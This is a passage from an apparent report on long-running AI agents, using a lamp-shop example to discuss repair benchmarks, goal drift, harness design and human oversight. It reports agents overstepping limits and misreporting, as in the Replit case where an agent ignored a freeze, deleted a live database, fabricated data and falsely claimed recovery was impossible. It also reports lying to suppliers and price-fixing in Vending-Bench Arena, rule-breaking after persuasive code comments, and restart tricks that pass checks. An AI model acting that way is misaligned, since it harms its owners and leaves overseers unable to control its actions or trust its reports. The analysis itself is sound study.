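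The agent doesn't always need a diagnosis before it acts. Suppose undoing last night's change takes five minutes, while finding and repairing the fault takes 35. If last night's change is the cause with probability $p$, undoing it first takes an average of

$$5 + 35(1-p)$$

minutes. That is less than 35 whenever $p$ is above one in seven. At $p = 0.4$, the average is 26 minutes. But the calculation assumes that undoing the change does no harm.

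#### Separate scores for diagnosis and repair

Site reliability engineering, or SRE, is the work of keeping online services running. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 problems to fix in running copies of services such as a hotel-booking site. The agents could read logs and measurements and change the system. They submitted a written diagnosis, then attempted a repair without being told whether the diagnosis was right.

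A language model graded the diagnoses using nine yes-or-no questions, and agreed with a human expert on 95% of a sample of 100. Programs checked whether the fault was gone and the service had recovered. Each agent tried each problem three times, with these results:

| Agent and model | Right diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Repair after right diagnosis | Repair after wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
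| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 84% | 54% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 89% | 62% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 76% | 35% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 68% | 22% |

Agents sometimes failed to repair faults they had diagnosed correctly, and often repaired faults they had misdiagnosed. Stratus, a harness designed for this work, can undo a failed attempt and try again. With Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Every agent succeeded more often after a correct diagnosis, but this doesn't prove that the diagnosis helped, because some faults are easier both to diagnose and to repair.

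A repair without a diagnosis can also leave the cause in place. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench, an earlier test, an agent could pass 8 of 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting parts of the system, which cleared the alert but left the defect. Their own test, *SREGym*, checks the state of the system instead of its alerts, so repeated restarts shouldn't be enough to pass.

The results above come from systems with only the target fault. When the researchers added brief, harmless disturbances, every agent diagnosed fewer faults correctly. Agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, and in several cases they found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit. New kinds of fault were harder still. Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 61% of attempts on problems from earlier tests, but in only 28% of attempts on new kinds.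 In one of these, a disk intermittently returned errors, but the agents blamed the application and none suggested checking the disk.

#### Sixty faults in an hour

Each *SREGym* problem ends when the agent submits its repair, but real faults can overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) introduced about 60 faults into a running service over an hour, so around six were active at once. Some of the faults came from software updates that had passed their tests. The harness called the agent every two minutes and gave it a history of alerts, but the agent had to work out which alerts belonged together.

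The researchers tested nine kinds of agent, each with two models, and a rule-based program. The best results at each stage were:

| Stage | Best share of faults |
|---|---|
| Linking at least one alert to the right incident | 77.5% |
| Identifying the faulty service and the exact cause | 49.1% |
| Repairing the fault while it was active | 2.4% |

The rule-based program had the highest repair rate and came second overall, with 33.5 points out of 100. The winner, with 41.3, used fixed rules to group the alerts and called a language model every two minutes to diagnose faults and plan repairs.

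The repair rate isn't directly comparable with the much higher 78.5% in *SREGym*, because faults in *SRE-Marathon* lasted only four to 12 minutes before the test removed them. Agents typically took about three minutes to report a fault, and the few successful repairs usually took seven minutes or more. Many repairs that would have worked in normal operation therefore came too late to count. *SRE-Marathon* also limited spending to $8 per run and used two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so its results don't show what the most capable models could do.

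The number of simultaneous faults probably matters too. One agent handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten and none in the full test, though other conditions also differed between these runs. As faults accumulated in the full test, the same agent went from about four incident reports per call to more than 35, but still rarely attempted repairs. Some of the shopkeeping agents also noticed problems without acting on them.

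Agents can lose time by trying the wrong repairs first. In two attempts at the same kind of fault, a service was running the wrong version of its software and needed to be returned to the previous one. One agent did this within about three minutes. Claude Code also identified the affected service, but it first tried two settings changes that didn't help and a third change that the harness blocked. It then restored the previous version too late for the repair to take effect before the fault expired. In a live shop, each wrong attempt would also have changed a system that customers were using.

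### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building a website for a database of business contacts on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the software. He had told the agent not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). After nine days of work, he ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database.

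SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) adds that the agent ignored an instruction to show every proposed change before making it. It also made up reports and user data, and claimed that recovery was impossible. Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized* (2025) reports that the agent later called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part". Its apology and its claim to have "panicked" are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done.

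An agent can try again after a failed test, but it can't restore a database after deleting the only copy. In the repair formula, the chance of fixing that fault is zero, however capable the agent is.

But Lemkin's data wasn't lost. Replit recovered it, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, and The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's introductory documentation described a way to return an app, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. The agent had therefore made a second mistake by saying the deletion was permanent, and Lemkin seems to have believed it. An owner who believed this might spend days re-entering records that could be restored in a few clicks.

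The incident shows that telling an agent not to change anything offers limited protection while the agent still has the access it needs to delete data. One case can't show how often agents damage live systems, and much of the public evidence for this one comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots.

Even a working rollback loses recent data in a live business. Replit's version discards everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own changes. If the lamp shop takes ten orders a day and copies its database every night, restoring the last copy would erase five orders on average. The customers would still have paid, so the agent would have to reconstruct their orders from the payment company's records. With hourly copies, the shop would lose, on average, about one order in every five rollbacks.

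Backups therefore change which risks are worth taking. The lamp shop takes ten $50 orders a day, so half an hour of downtime costs it about $10. Suppose a quick repair would save that half hour but might wipe the order records. If losing the records would cost $2,000, the agent should take the risk only if the chance of wiping them is below 0.5%. If a recent backup limits the loss to $20, the repair is worth trying as long as that chance is below 50%.

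## Drifting away from the assigned goal

*Goal drift* is a change in what an agent pursues during a run, even though its instructions stay the same. An agent that keeps good records and repairs every fault it finds can still end the year working toward something its owner never asked for.

Suppose the lamp shop's owner tells the agent to make as much profit as it can. In month one, it prices every lamp above cost. By month five, after hundreds of discount requests from customers, it sells many lamps at a loss and describes its job as keeping customers happy. That would be goal drift, but the losses alone wouldn't prove it, because they could have other causes.

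### Telling drift from its lookalikes

| What has gone wrong | In the lamp shop | What should correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | The agent puts pleasing customers ahead of profit | Restating the goal |
| A forgotten fact | The agent wants profit but has lost the note that a lamp costs $30 | Restating the cost |
| Failure at an unchanged goal | The agent knows the goal and the cost, but overestimates how many lamps a discount will sell | A better method or a more capable model |
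| Means the owner would reject | The agent makes a profit by inventing quotes from rival wholesalers | A rule against doing so |

Luna's attendance policy was a forgotten fact in this sense, since Luna could apply the policy once somebody made it look.

Based on the table, the owner can test for drift by restating the goal, without adding any facts, and checking whether the agent goes back to pricing as it did in month one. A reminder can also affect an agent that hasn't drifted, by adding emphasis, so the owner should try the same reminder on a copy of the agent from month one. If the reminder raises the average margin by two points in month one and ten in month five, the extra eight points are evidence of drift. If it raises the margin by ten points both times, the instruction was probably too weak from the start.

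An agent that doesn't respond to the reminder may still have drifted, because months of discounts in its context window may influence it more than one sentence does. To test this, the owner can start a new agent with the same goal, stock and facts, but without the old messages. If the new agent prices the lamps properly, the old messages probably caused the drift.

The owner can use a method from a 2025 paper by Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues to check whether the agent simply lacks the ability to do the job. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tests a model on the parts of a job to find out what it can do, then measures how fully it uses those abilities toward its goal. If the lamp shop's agent can calculate the margin on a discounted lamp when asked, but doesn't do so when setting prices, its failure isn't due to an inability to do the arithmetic.

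An agent's results can get much worse over a run even if it doesn't drift from its goal. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026), agents did tasks of increasing length, and each doubling of the length cut their odds of success by about 36%. At that rate, an agent that completes 90% of two-step tasks would complete about 61% of 32-step tasks. The study attributes the decline to the difficulty of carrying out many dependent steps, which can make an agent fail even when its goal hasn't changed.

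### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment firm. The agent managed a portfolio, and its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its context window) assigned it one goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served only one of the two goals, so money invested toward one was unavailable for the other.

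In one experiment, the agent traded for 30 simulated quarters while messages pushed it toward the other goal. It read about competitors' success and received emails from unhappy stakeholders, though none of them directly told it to change its goal. If it began to stray, it also received articles praising the new direction.

In another experiment, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, as a step toward reducing emissions, and then return to the emissions goal on its own once the fund reached a certain size. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters that followed.

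Their action score compares each run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no temporary goal. If the agent put a share $\phi_b$ of its available budget into the right stocks in the baseline and $\phi_e$ in the test, its drift through action is

$$GD_{\text{action}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

An agent that invested 80% correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test scores 0.2. The baseline helps separate drift from inability, because an agent that can't tell the two groups of stocks apart does badly in both runs.

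The inaction score covers stocks that the agent bought during the temporary phase and should have sold afterward. If these make up a share $\psi_e$ of the final portfolio, compared with $\psi_b$ in the baseline, then

$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b).$$

Of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal most reliably. In 240 runs, it never scored above zero for drift through action. Even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, which filled more than 90,000 tokens, it showed only slight drift through inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Across the models, inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores. In the lamp shop, an example would be an agent that stops offering new discounts but leaves the old discount codes running.

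But Sonnet's steadiness depended on the prompt. When the system prompt only stated the profit goal, Sonnet's action score under pressure exceeded 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. Adding that profit was the "one and only goal" and that emissions should be ignored greatly reduced drift in every model. Some of the drift under the shorter prompt may therefore have come from models reinterpreting a vague goal. A human fund manager who receives a stream of emails about pollution might also wonder whether the firm still wants profit at any cost.

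### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With an explicit prompt, all the newer models stayed at or very near zero drift for 30 quarters. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. The researchers gave each model the record of a 30-quarter run by GPT-4o mini and had it continue for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking generally moved further from the goal. The thinking versions of Gemini and Sonnet usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

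Part of this inherited drift came from the portfolio. The score depends on what the agent currently holds, so a new model starts with its predecessor's bad score and has to sell stocks to improve it. In a harder version with a temporary goal, most models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks, which looks more like unfinished work than a changed goal. But unfinished selling doesn't explain why Qwen3 and Gemini took new actions that made their scores worse.

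The same situation arises whenever a business owner upgrades the model. The new model running the lamp shop would inherit its predecessor's messages and notes, and might continue the discounts because the record is full of them.

The problem was much smaller in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. When newer models took over a run that had already drifted, only Qwen3 showed notable drift afterward. Sorting a queue is simpler than trading, which may make it easier to return to the assigned goal. Drift scores count any departure from that goal, even one many people would want, such as treating the sickest patients first.

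In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work closer to maintaining a shop's website. Each agent completed 12 coding tasks under a standing rule, while comments in the code contained arguments against it. When the rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check, GPT-5 mini followed it at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. The researchers shuffled the task order, so harder tasks at the end can't explain the change.

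When the rule favored security and the comments favored speed, GPT-5 mini showed little drift. When it did drift, it seems to have moved toward something its training had taught it to value. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, because it drifted away from protecting users' privacy. An agent with a profit goal is most likely to drift toward generosity, as Anthropic suspected its office shopkeeper did.

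Some rule-breaking in this study was probably not drift. Even without comments to persuade them, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke a rule that told them to write passwords into the code. A separate model checked these runs for deliberate violations and found none, so the agents may just have failed to follow the rule. It did find that GPT-5 mini had explicitly planned its violations in the security-check case.

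Even a planned violation can be an attempt to serve the owner. Some of the comments claimed to come from security reviewers or to report a legal requirement. An agent that believed them had new information about what the owner wanted, though asking first would have been safer.

### Why an agent drifts

Researchers have proposed three causes of drift: recent text outweighs old instructions, the agent imitates its own past actions, and its surroundings keep pushing it toward another goal.

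There is some direct evidence that instructions lose influence as a conversation grows. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports a test in which Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always obeyed an instruction to include an incident number. A shop's agent might likewise keep adding the returns address to every email long after it had begun to ignore a ban on promising refunds.

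The amount of text alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, agents drifted much less in nearly every case, although the original instructions were just as far back. *How Fast Do Agents Rot* also found that padding the context didn't make success fall faster as tasks got longer, but shortening it did, so deleting old messages is a risky remedy.

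To test whether agents drift by imitating their own past behavior, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's past messages and tool calls with nonsense and kept the messages it had received. Drift scores rose with the amount of nonsense. The models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also can't trade, so it gets a high drift score even if it isn't pursuing another goal.

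Menon and colleagues found clearer evidence by letting an agent pursue profit for 15 quarters, then editing its system prompt to make the goal reducing emissions. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet with thinking usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. This shows that a record of past actions can outweigh the current instructions, though it isn't drift as defined above, because the instructions changed. Thinking also protected models from self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes lead it to make more.

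The evidence is strongest for outside pressure, because researchers can add or remove it while keeping the task the same. In one experiment by Saebo and colleagues, GPT-5 mini never broke a rule against anonymizing user data until the researchers added comments in favor of privacy, and then it broke the rule almost every time. Arike and colleagues found that messages were best at drawing agents away from their goal when they appealed to helpfulness, for example by describing the needs of pension funds. The pressure in these experiments is always in one direction, whereas an agent running a shop has customers who ask for lower prices and a bank balance that gives it a reason to refuse.

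The causes can also reinforce each other. A persistent customer might persuade the agent to give one discount, and the agent might then give more by copying that example from its record. If so, removing the pressure wouldn't be enough to end the drift. This fits the difficulty newer models had when they took over from GPT-4o mini.

### What reminders do

*FINPERSONA-BENCH* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) used a test similar to the restatement test on 18 models. Each agent traded a single stock for 200 simulated days with one of three goals: preserve capital, balance risk, or grow quickly. One version of the agent had the goal only in its standing instructions, and another also received it every day.

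When the market crashed, the agents without reminders suffered larger losses. The gap between them and the agents with reminders was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the run as in the first, and Safder and colleagues interpret this as a goal gradually losing its influence. But they measured each agent's largest fall from a peak so far, which can never shrink, so a constant difference in caution could also produce a growing gap. They also describe the agent without reminders as stateless, choosing each trade from its instructions and the current market data. If so, it had no growing history that could outweigh its instructions.

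In a flat market, where there was no good reason to trade, the effect of reminders depended on the agent's goal. In 17 of the 18 models, they moved agents told to preserve capital closer to their target of holding only cash. In 16 of the 18, they moved agents told to grow quickly further from their target of 20% cash. Repeating an instruction to trade decisively apparently led these agents to trade when they should have waited. The restatement test therefore needs a comparison from the start of the run.

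There is also some evidence that drift levels off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More*, measured how far small models' predictions of the next word diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which knew the original goal. If $D_t$ is the divergence at turn $t$, they describe its average change as

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t.$$

When $b$ is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink, and $D$ settles at $-a/b$. The earlier formula for faults and repairs has the same form, with $a = e$ and $b = -(e+r)$. Here, reminders provide some of the repair. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the estimated long-run divergence for Llama 3.1 8B by about 14%, from 20.4 to 17.6, though the models sometimes began to drift again.

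The study doesn't show that drift in a business would settle at a level the owner could accept. Its conversations were very short compared with a year of trading, and it also counts harmless differences in wording as divergence.

### Lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena is the competitive version of Andon Labs' simulation. Several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. As in the single-agent version, the goal is to maximize the money balance.

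Some agents have drifted from their assigned goal by deceiving suppliers and colluding with competitors. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer so it could dictate that competitor's prices. When competing against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price collusion. In separate business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

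Inc. quotes an earlier email in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed prices of $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water to a competitor. Futurism reports that the model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. The denial may have been another lie, or the agent may have forgotten because the old emails were no longer in its context window.

In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. If three sellers share the customers equally at $2.15, each makes about 22 cents per customer in the market, but a seller that attracts everyone at $2.14 makes 64 cents, at least until the others respond. Sol finished first with about $7,400, according to TechFeed.

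Arguably, this was obedience, because making the agreement and breaking it both served the stated goal. Sol broke its promise at once, rather than after months of gradual drift. Reminding it to maximize its balance would have given it no reason to stop.

An agent that fixes prices has arguably drifted from its assigned goal, because an owner who asks for profit normally means legal profit, and price-fixing between competitors is a crime in the United States. Fable 5's plan to control a competitor could also be a sign that it had begun to pursue power for its own sake.

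But a departure from the owner's wishes is drift only if it develops during the run. An agent that lies in its first week has misjudged or ignored the limits of its assignment. Fable 5's plan to control the competitor is also weak evidence of a new goal, because its reasoning described that control as an opportunity to profit.

On the available evidence, the misconduct belongs in the last row of the table, with means the owner would reject, as do the false invoices in the Bottleneck Labs trial. Calling it "strict obedience" isn't quite right either, because the goal didn't require dishonesty. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deception, according to Distill Intelligence's summary of Andon Labs' posts. Andon Labs also found no deception by Opus 4.8, although that model still joined some cartels. The models had similar instructions but chose different means.

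Andon Labs could look for drift by adding a rule against lying and price-fixing, then counting violations in each simulated month. If agents followed the rule in January, broke it in November and followed it again after a reminder, that would be good evidence of drift.

### Fifteen days in Emergence World

Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* is a simulation designed to reveal behavior that appears only over long periods. In May 2026, the company ran five simulated societies for up to 15 days. Each had ten agents with lasting memories and more than 120 tools, including one for arson, according to *Emergence World*, a newsletter account. The agents had to earn credits to survive, and they could propose and vote on rules.

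The simulation's co-creators, including Emergence AI's chief executive, Satya Nitta, concluded that over long periods agents "do not simply follow static rules mechanically" and begin to explore the rules' boundaries, as Fortune (2026) reports. The outcomes differed greatly:

| Model running the agents | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No crimes and a largely stable democracy |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 crimes in 15 days |
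| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 crimes, and every agent dead within four days |
| GPT-5 mini | Almost no crimes, but many agents died because they failed at survival tasks |
| A mixture of models | Claude agents began to use coercion |

The figure for Gemini and the outcomes for GPT-5 mini and the mixed society come from Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson, violence* (2026), a brief news item.

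These results give little support to the idea that agents generally stop following their initial rules over a long run. Claude's society reached the end without a crime. Grok's collapsed so early that its agents may never have followed the rules reliably. Gemini's agents committed more crimes in total than Grok's, but both societies averaged about 46 a day. The totals don't show whether the rate was steady from the first day, which would mean that agents ignored the rules throughout, or rose over time, which would fit drift. GPT-5 mini's agents seem to have kept their original goal but failed to achieve it.

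The mixed society is the most interesting case because Claude's agents behaved differently when they were among other models. This fits the evidence that an agent's surroundings can push it away from its instructions. But each condition was run only once, and the ten agents in a run aren't independent tests because they react to one another. A single early act of arson could have changed the rest of the run. The models also weren't the strongest available at the time, and several newer ones have appeared since.

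Since the agents could vote to change their rules, some departures from the original rules may have been legitimate. A clearer test would keep the rules fixed and run each society many times, reminding the agents of the rules on day ten in half of the runs. If crime rose in every run before day ten and then fell only in the runs with the reminder, the agents had probably drifted.

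## Dividing the work among programs, agents and people

A long record of past discounts can draw an agent away from its goal, so one remedy is to restart it more often with a fresh context. Designers of long-running harnesses often go further and divide the work into short tasks whose completion the agent can check. In the lamp shop, handling a single complaint has a clear end even though running the shop does not, so it resembles the small builds that agents do well.

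### One cycle of work

Suppose a customer emails the lamp shop to say that her new lamp flickers. The work could go like this:

1. The email wakes the agent, which starts with an empty context window. A timer could wake it too, for example at nine every morning.
2. The agent reads the shop's goal, the returns policy and the customer's past orders.
3. It does one job, which is to send a replacement lamp.
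4. It checks the courier's system to confirm that the parcel exists.
5. It records what it did, with the date, and adds that the wholesaler's latest batch may be faulty.
6. It stops.

Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, the documentation for its commercial agent-hosting service, describes such an agent as existing continuously but running intermittently. Web requests, emails and timers can wake it. Data saved to its database survives while it sleeps, but anything held only in working memory is lost.

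The riskiest moment is after the agent acts but before it records the action. If the server crashes after the agent orders a parcel but before it records the order, the agent will find the complaint unanswered in its next session and send another lamp. Cloudflare lets programmers save progress before and after each costly step, and give each job a key so that a message delivered twice doesn't start the job twice. But a crash can still happen just before the save, so the agent should also check with the courier for an existing parcel before ordering one.

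### Anthropic's harnesses of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) applies the cycle to building a large web application, a copy of the company's chat site. Without special arrangements, the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with features half finished. In later sessions, the agent sometimes saw that much of the site existed and declared the job done.

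In the harness, the first session writes a list of more than 200 features and marks them all as failing. Each later session reads the notes and the history of code changes, starts the application and tests its basic functions. It then builds one feature, tests it, saves the code and updates the notes. Each part addresses a failure that Anthropic had observed, and most have an equivalent in a shop:

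| Failure | Remedy in the harness | Equivalent in the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the project finished too early | A list of features, each failing until tested | A list of promises the shop hasn't yet kept |
| Leaving faults or undocumented work | A basic test at the start of each session, then saved code and notes at the end | A daily test purchase and a dated log |
| Marking a feature as done without proper testing | Using the site in a browser as a customer would | Checking that a refund reached the customer |
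| Wasting time working out how to run the application | A script that starts it | Instructions for reaching each supplier and account |

The test at the start of each session does the most to stop errors from accumulating, because the agent finds faults left by earlier sessions before building on them. A fresh context window also removes old messages that might contribute to drift, but bad decisions recorded in the notes remain.

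In a 2026 successor, Anthropic divided the work among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator tests it in a browser. The evaluator is a separate agent because agents tend to praise their own work. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what counts as finished. For one part of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria.

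Early versions of the evaluator were too lenient. They found real faults, reasoned that the faults were minor, and approved the work. The developer had to read the evaluator's logs and revise its instructions several times. Even so, he found it much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make the generator critical of its own work. The chief executive agent in Anthropic's office shop was also too lenient, so a shop that adds a supervising agent should expect to spend time making it stricter.

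Newer models have made some parts of these harnesses unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush to finish as it approached its context limit, so the earlier harness cleared the context window between sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and the developer dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6 he also stopped dividing the build into stages, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that a harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date.

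A shop has a more lasting reason to divide its work, because complaints and deliveries arrive one at a time however capable the model is. Better models may need fewer artificial breaks, but they'll still need a reliable record of what happened while they weren't running.

### The same model with and without a harness

In Anthropic's own comparison, the harness produced the better result. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a game maker, once by itself and once in the three-agent harness. Working alone, the model produced a game in which the characters didn't respond to any key. In the harness, it produced a playable game, though a wall blocked the way through a level.

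The harness also cost more than 20 times as much. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk by two Anthropic employees, put its run at about six hours and $200. The same money would have paid for 20 attempts by the model alone. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of producing a playable game, the probability of at least one success would have been $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, although someone would have had to play all 20 games to learn which ones worked. With only one run of each kind, judged by the harness's developer, we can't tell which is the better use of $200.

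*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, has a more careful comparison. Two models each worked on 14 long tasks for 12 hours under three arrangements, usually with three runs per task. In the first, the agent kept one session going. In another, it also set itself an explicit goal and could mark it complete only after validating the result. The last used fresh sessions that shared a progress file, much like Anthropic's 2025 harness. The average scores were:

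| | One session | One session with an explicit goal | Fresh sessions with a progress file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.6 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1 | 31.8 | 27.6 |

With both models, fresh sessions did better than the ordinary session on nine of the 14 tasks and worse on five. Two tasks accounted for more than four-fifths of GPT-5.4's gain from an explicit goal. The differences might have been larger against a bare model, because the ordinary session already kept the agent from stopping early and restarted it after crashes.

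Another *EdgeBench* experiment shows how much a fresh session depends on what earlier sessions leave behind. Claude Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts, with everything deleted between attempts. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 across 17 tasks, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1.

The closest test to shop work is a set of simulated retail customer-service tasks in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026). Adding a harness with an empty memory made no measurable difference to the scores of four models. One of them then gained about ten percentage points once the memory held what the system had learned. An owner who buys an elaborate memory system can therefore expect little from it until it contains something useful.

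Harnesses may help most when something has gone wrong. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution* (2026) removed the part of a harness that checks whether an action worked and organizes a recovery. In cases that needed recovery, success fell from 39.2% to 27.7% in one simulator of physical tasks and from 65.4% to 21.5% in another. Success on routine work hardly changed. If the same is true of a shop, a trial during a quiet week would show little benefit from the harness.

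More engineering doesn't reliably give better results either. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant advantage for those two coding products over METR's own more general harnesses. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study that ran the same model in 35 releases of one coding harness. The share of problems solved varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant upward trend. A harness update can evidently matter as much to an owner as a new model, and it can make results worse.

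None of these comparisons involved running a business for months. They support giving an agent checks and good records, but they don't show how much longer a shop would survive with them.

### Who does what in the lamp shop

Some jobs shouldn't wake the agent at all. Suppose the shop sells ten lamps a day of one model and the wholesaler takes seven days to deliver. It needs 70 lamps to cover an average delivery period. If orders arrive independently, demand over seven days typically varies by about $\sqrt{70}$, or eight lamps, so a reserve of 17 covers a variation twice that size. The rule is to reorder when

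$$\text{stock} + \text{lamps on order} \le 70 + 17 = 87.$$

A fixed program, like the baseline in *CEO-BENCH*, can apply this rule every hour for almost nothing. It also counts lamps already on order, so it avoids repeat purchases like those the Stockholm café's agent made.

An agent is more useful when nobody has written a rule and a mistake would cost little. A person should decide when a mistake would be hard to undo, or when somebody has to answer for the decision:

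| Job | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder lamps at 87 | Program | The rule is known and needs only numbers |
| Count failed payments every hour | Program, which wakes the agent if they rise | Counting is simple but finding the cause isn't |
| Answer a customer whose lamp interferes with her radio | Agent | The complaint is unusual and a replacement costs little |
| Refund an order of 30 lamps | Agent investigates, person approves | The agent can collect the facts, but the sum is large |
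| Sign a two-year contract with a wholesaler | Person | The shop can't easily leave it |
| Dismiss an employee | Person | It does serious harm if wrong, and the employer is responsible |

The division of work should change with experience. If the agent has answered 50 radio complaints the same way, a programmer can turn the answer into a rule. A program can also force an agent to follow a procedure. For example, Anthropic required the agent running its office shop to research prices before quoting them.

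A person who takes over a decision from an agent may still decide badly if they rely on the agent's record. For example, a manager who read only Luna's incomplete log of late arrivals would have thought the case much less serious than it was. For a contract or a dismissal, the person should see the original documents as well as the agent's summary.

Approval also takes time. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani (2026) warns that a request for approval can go unnoticed while the situation changes. If the owner takes three days to approve an order, the agent should check the wholesaler's price again before it pays.

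### When the tasks themselves are wrong

Suppose demand for the lamp falls from ten a day to two. The program keeps reordering when stock falls to 87, which is now more than six weeks' supply. It follows its rule, the deliveries arrive, and every check passes, even as unsold lamps fill the storeroom.

The owner could add a monthly task that compares the reorder level with recent sales. That would catch this fault, but it wouldn't reveal that customers now want lamps that also charge their phones. The shop has never sold one, so its sales figures contain no sign of the demand. Dividing the work into tasks that each have an end still leaves the open-ended job of deciding which tasks should exist.

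Anthropic's 2025 harness had a version of this problem. Its instructions allowed the agent to change only whether each feature in the feature list was marked as passing, so that it couldn't delete a test it was failing. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the fixed list could also force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

Agents don't always abandon a bad plan when they are free to do so. In one of METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan and realized only at the last step that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. Prabaker and Wilson found Opus 4.6 more willing to start again when work stopped improving against the evaluator's criteria. But those criteria defined good work for the agent, and an agent running a shop isn't given criteria for what to sell.

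Someone therefore has to look outside the task list, at competitors, customers' questions and things people searched for but didn't buy. An agent could do some of this as a separate job, with permission to propose changes to the list. The owner should keep responsibility for it until there is evidence that agents do it well.

### From coding to marketing at Monks

Monks, a marketing firm owned by S4 Capital, lets agents work unsupervised, sometimes for 36 to 48 hours, according to Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. Most of this work is coding on the firm's own software. Staff write the requirements, then several agents divide the job, test the code against those requirements and review one another's work.

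Wesley ter Haar, the firm's chief AI and revenue officer, said that coding agents had worked for that long without making mistakes. These long runs involved building software rather than operating a business. He has a commercial interest in the claim, which comes without measurements, and "no mistakes" may mean only that the code met the written requirements.

Monks is now adapting the method to social media and performance marketing, which is advertising judged by measurable results such as clicks. The agents act in response to a trend, a batch of comments or a post that is doing badly. Engagement data replaces the coding requirements. A client will move its social media work to this system early next year, so there are no results yet to compare with the coding runs.

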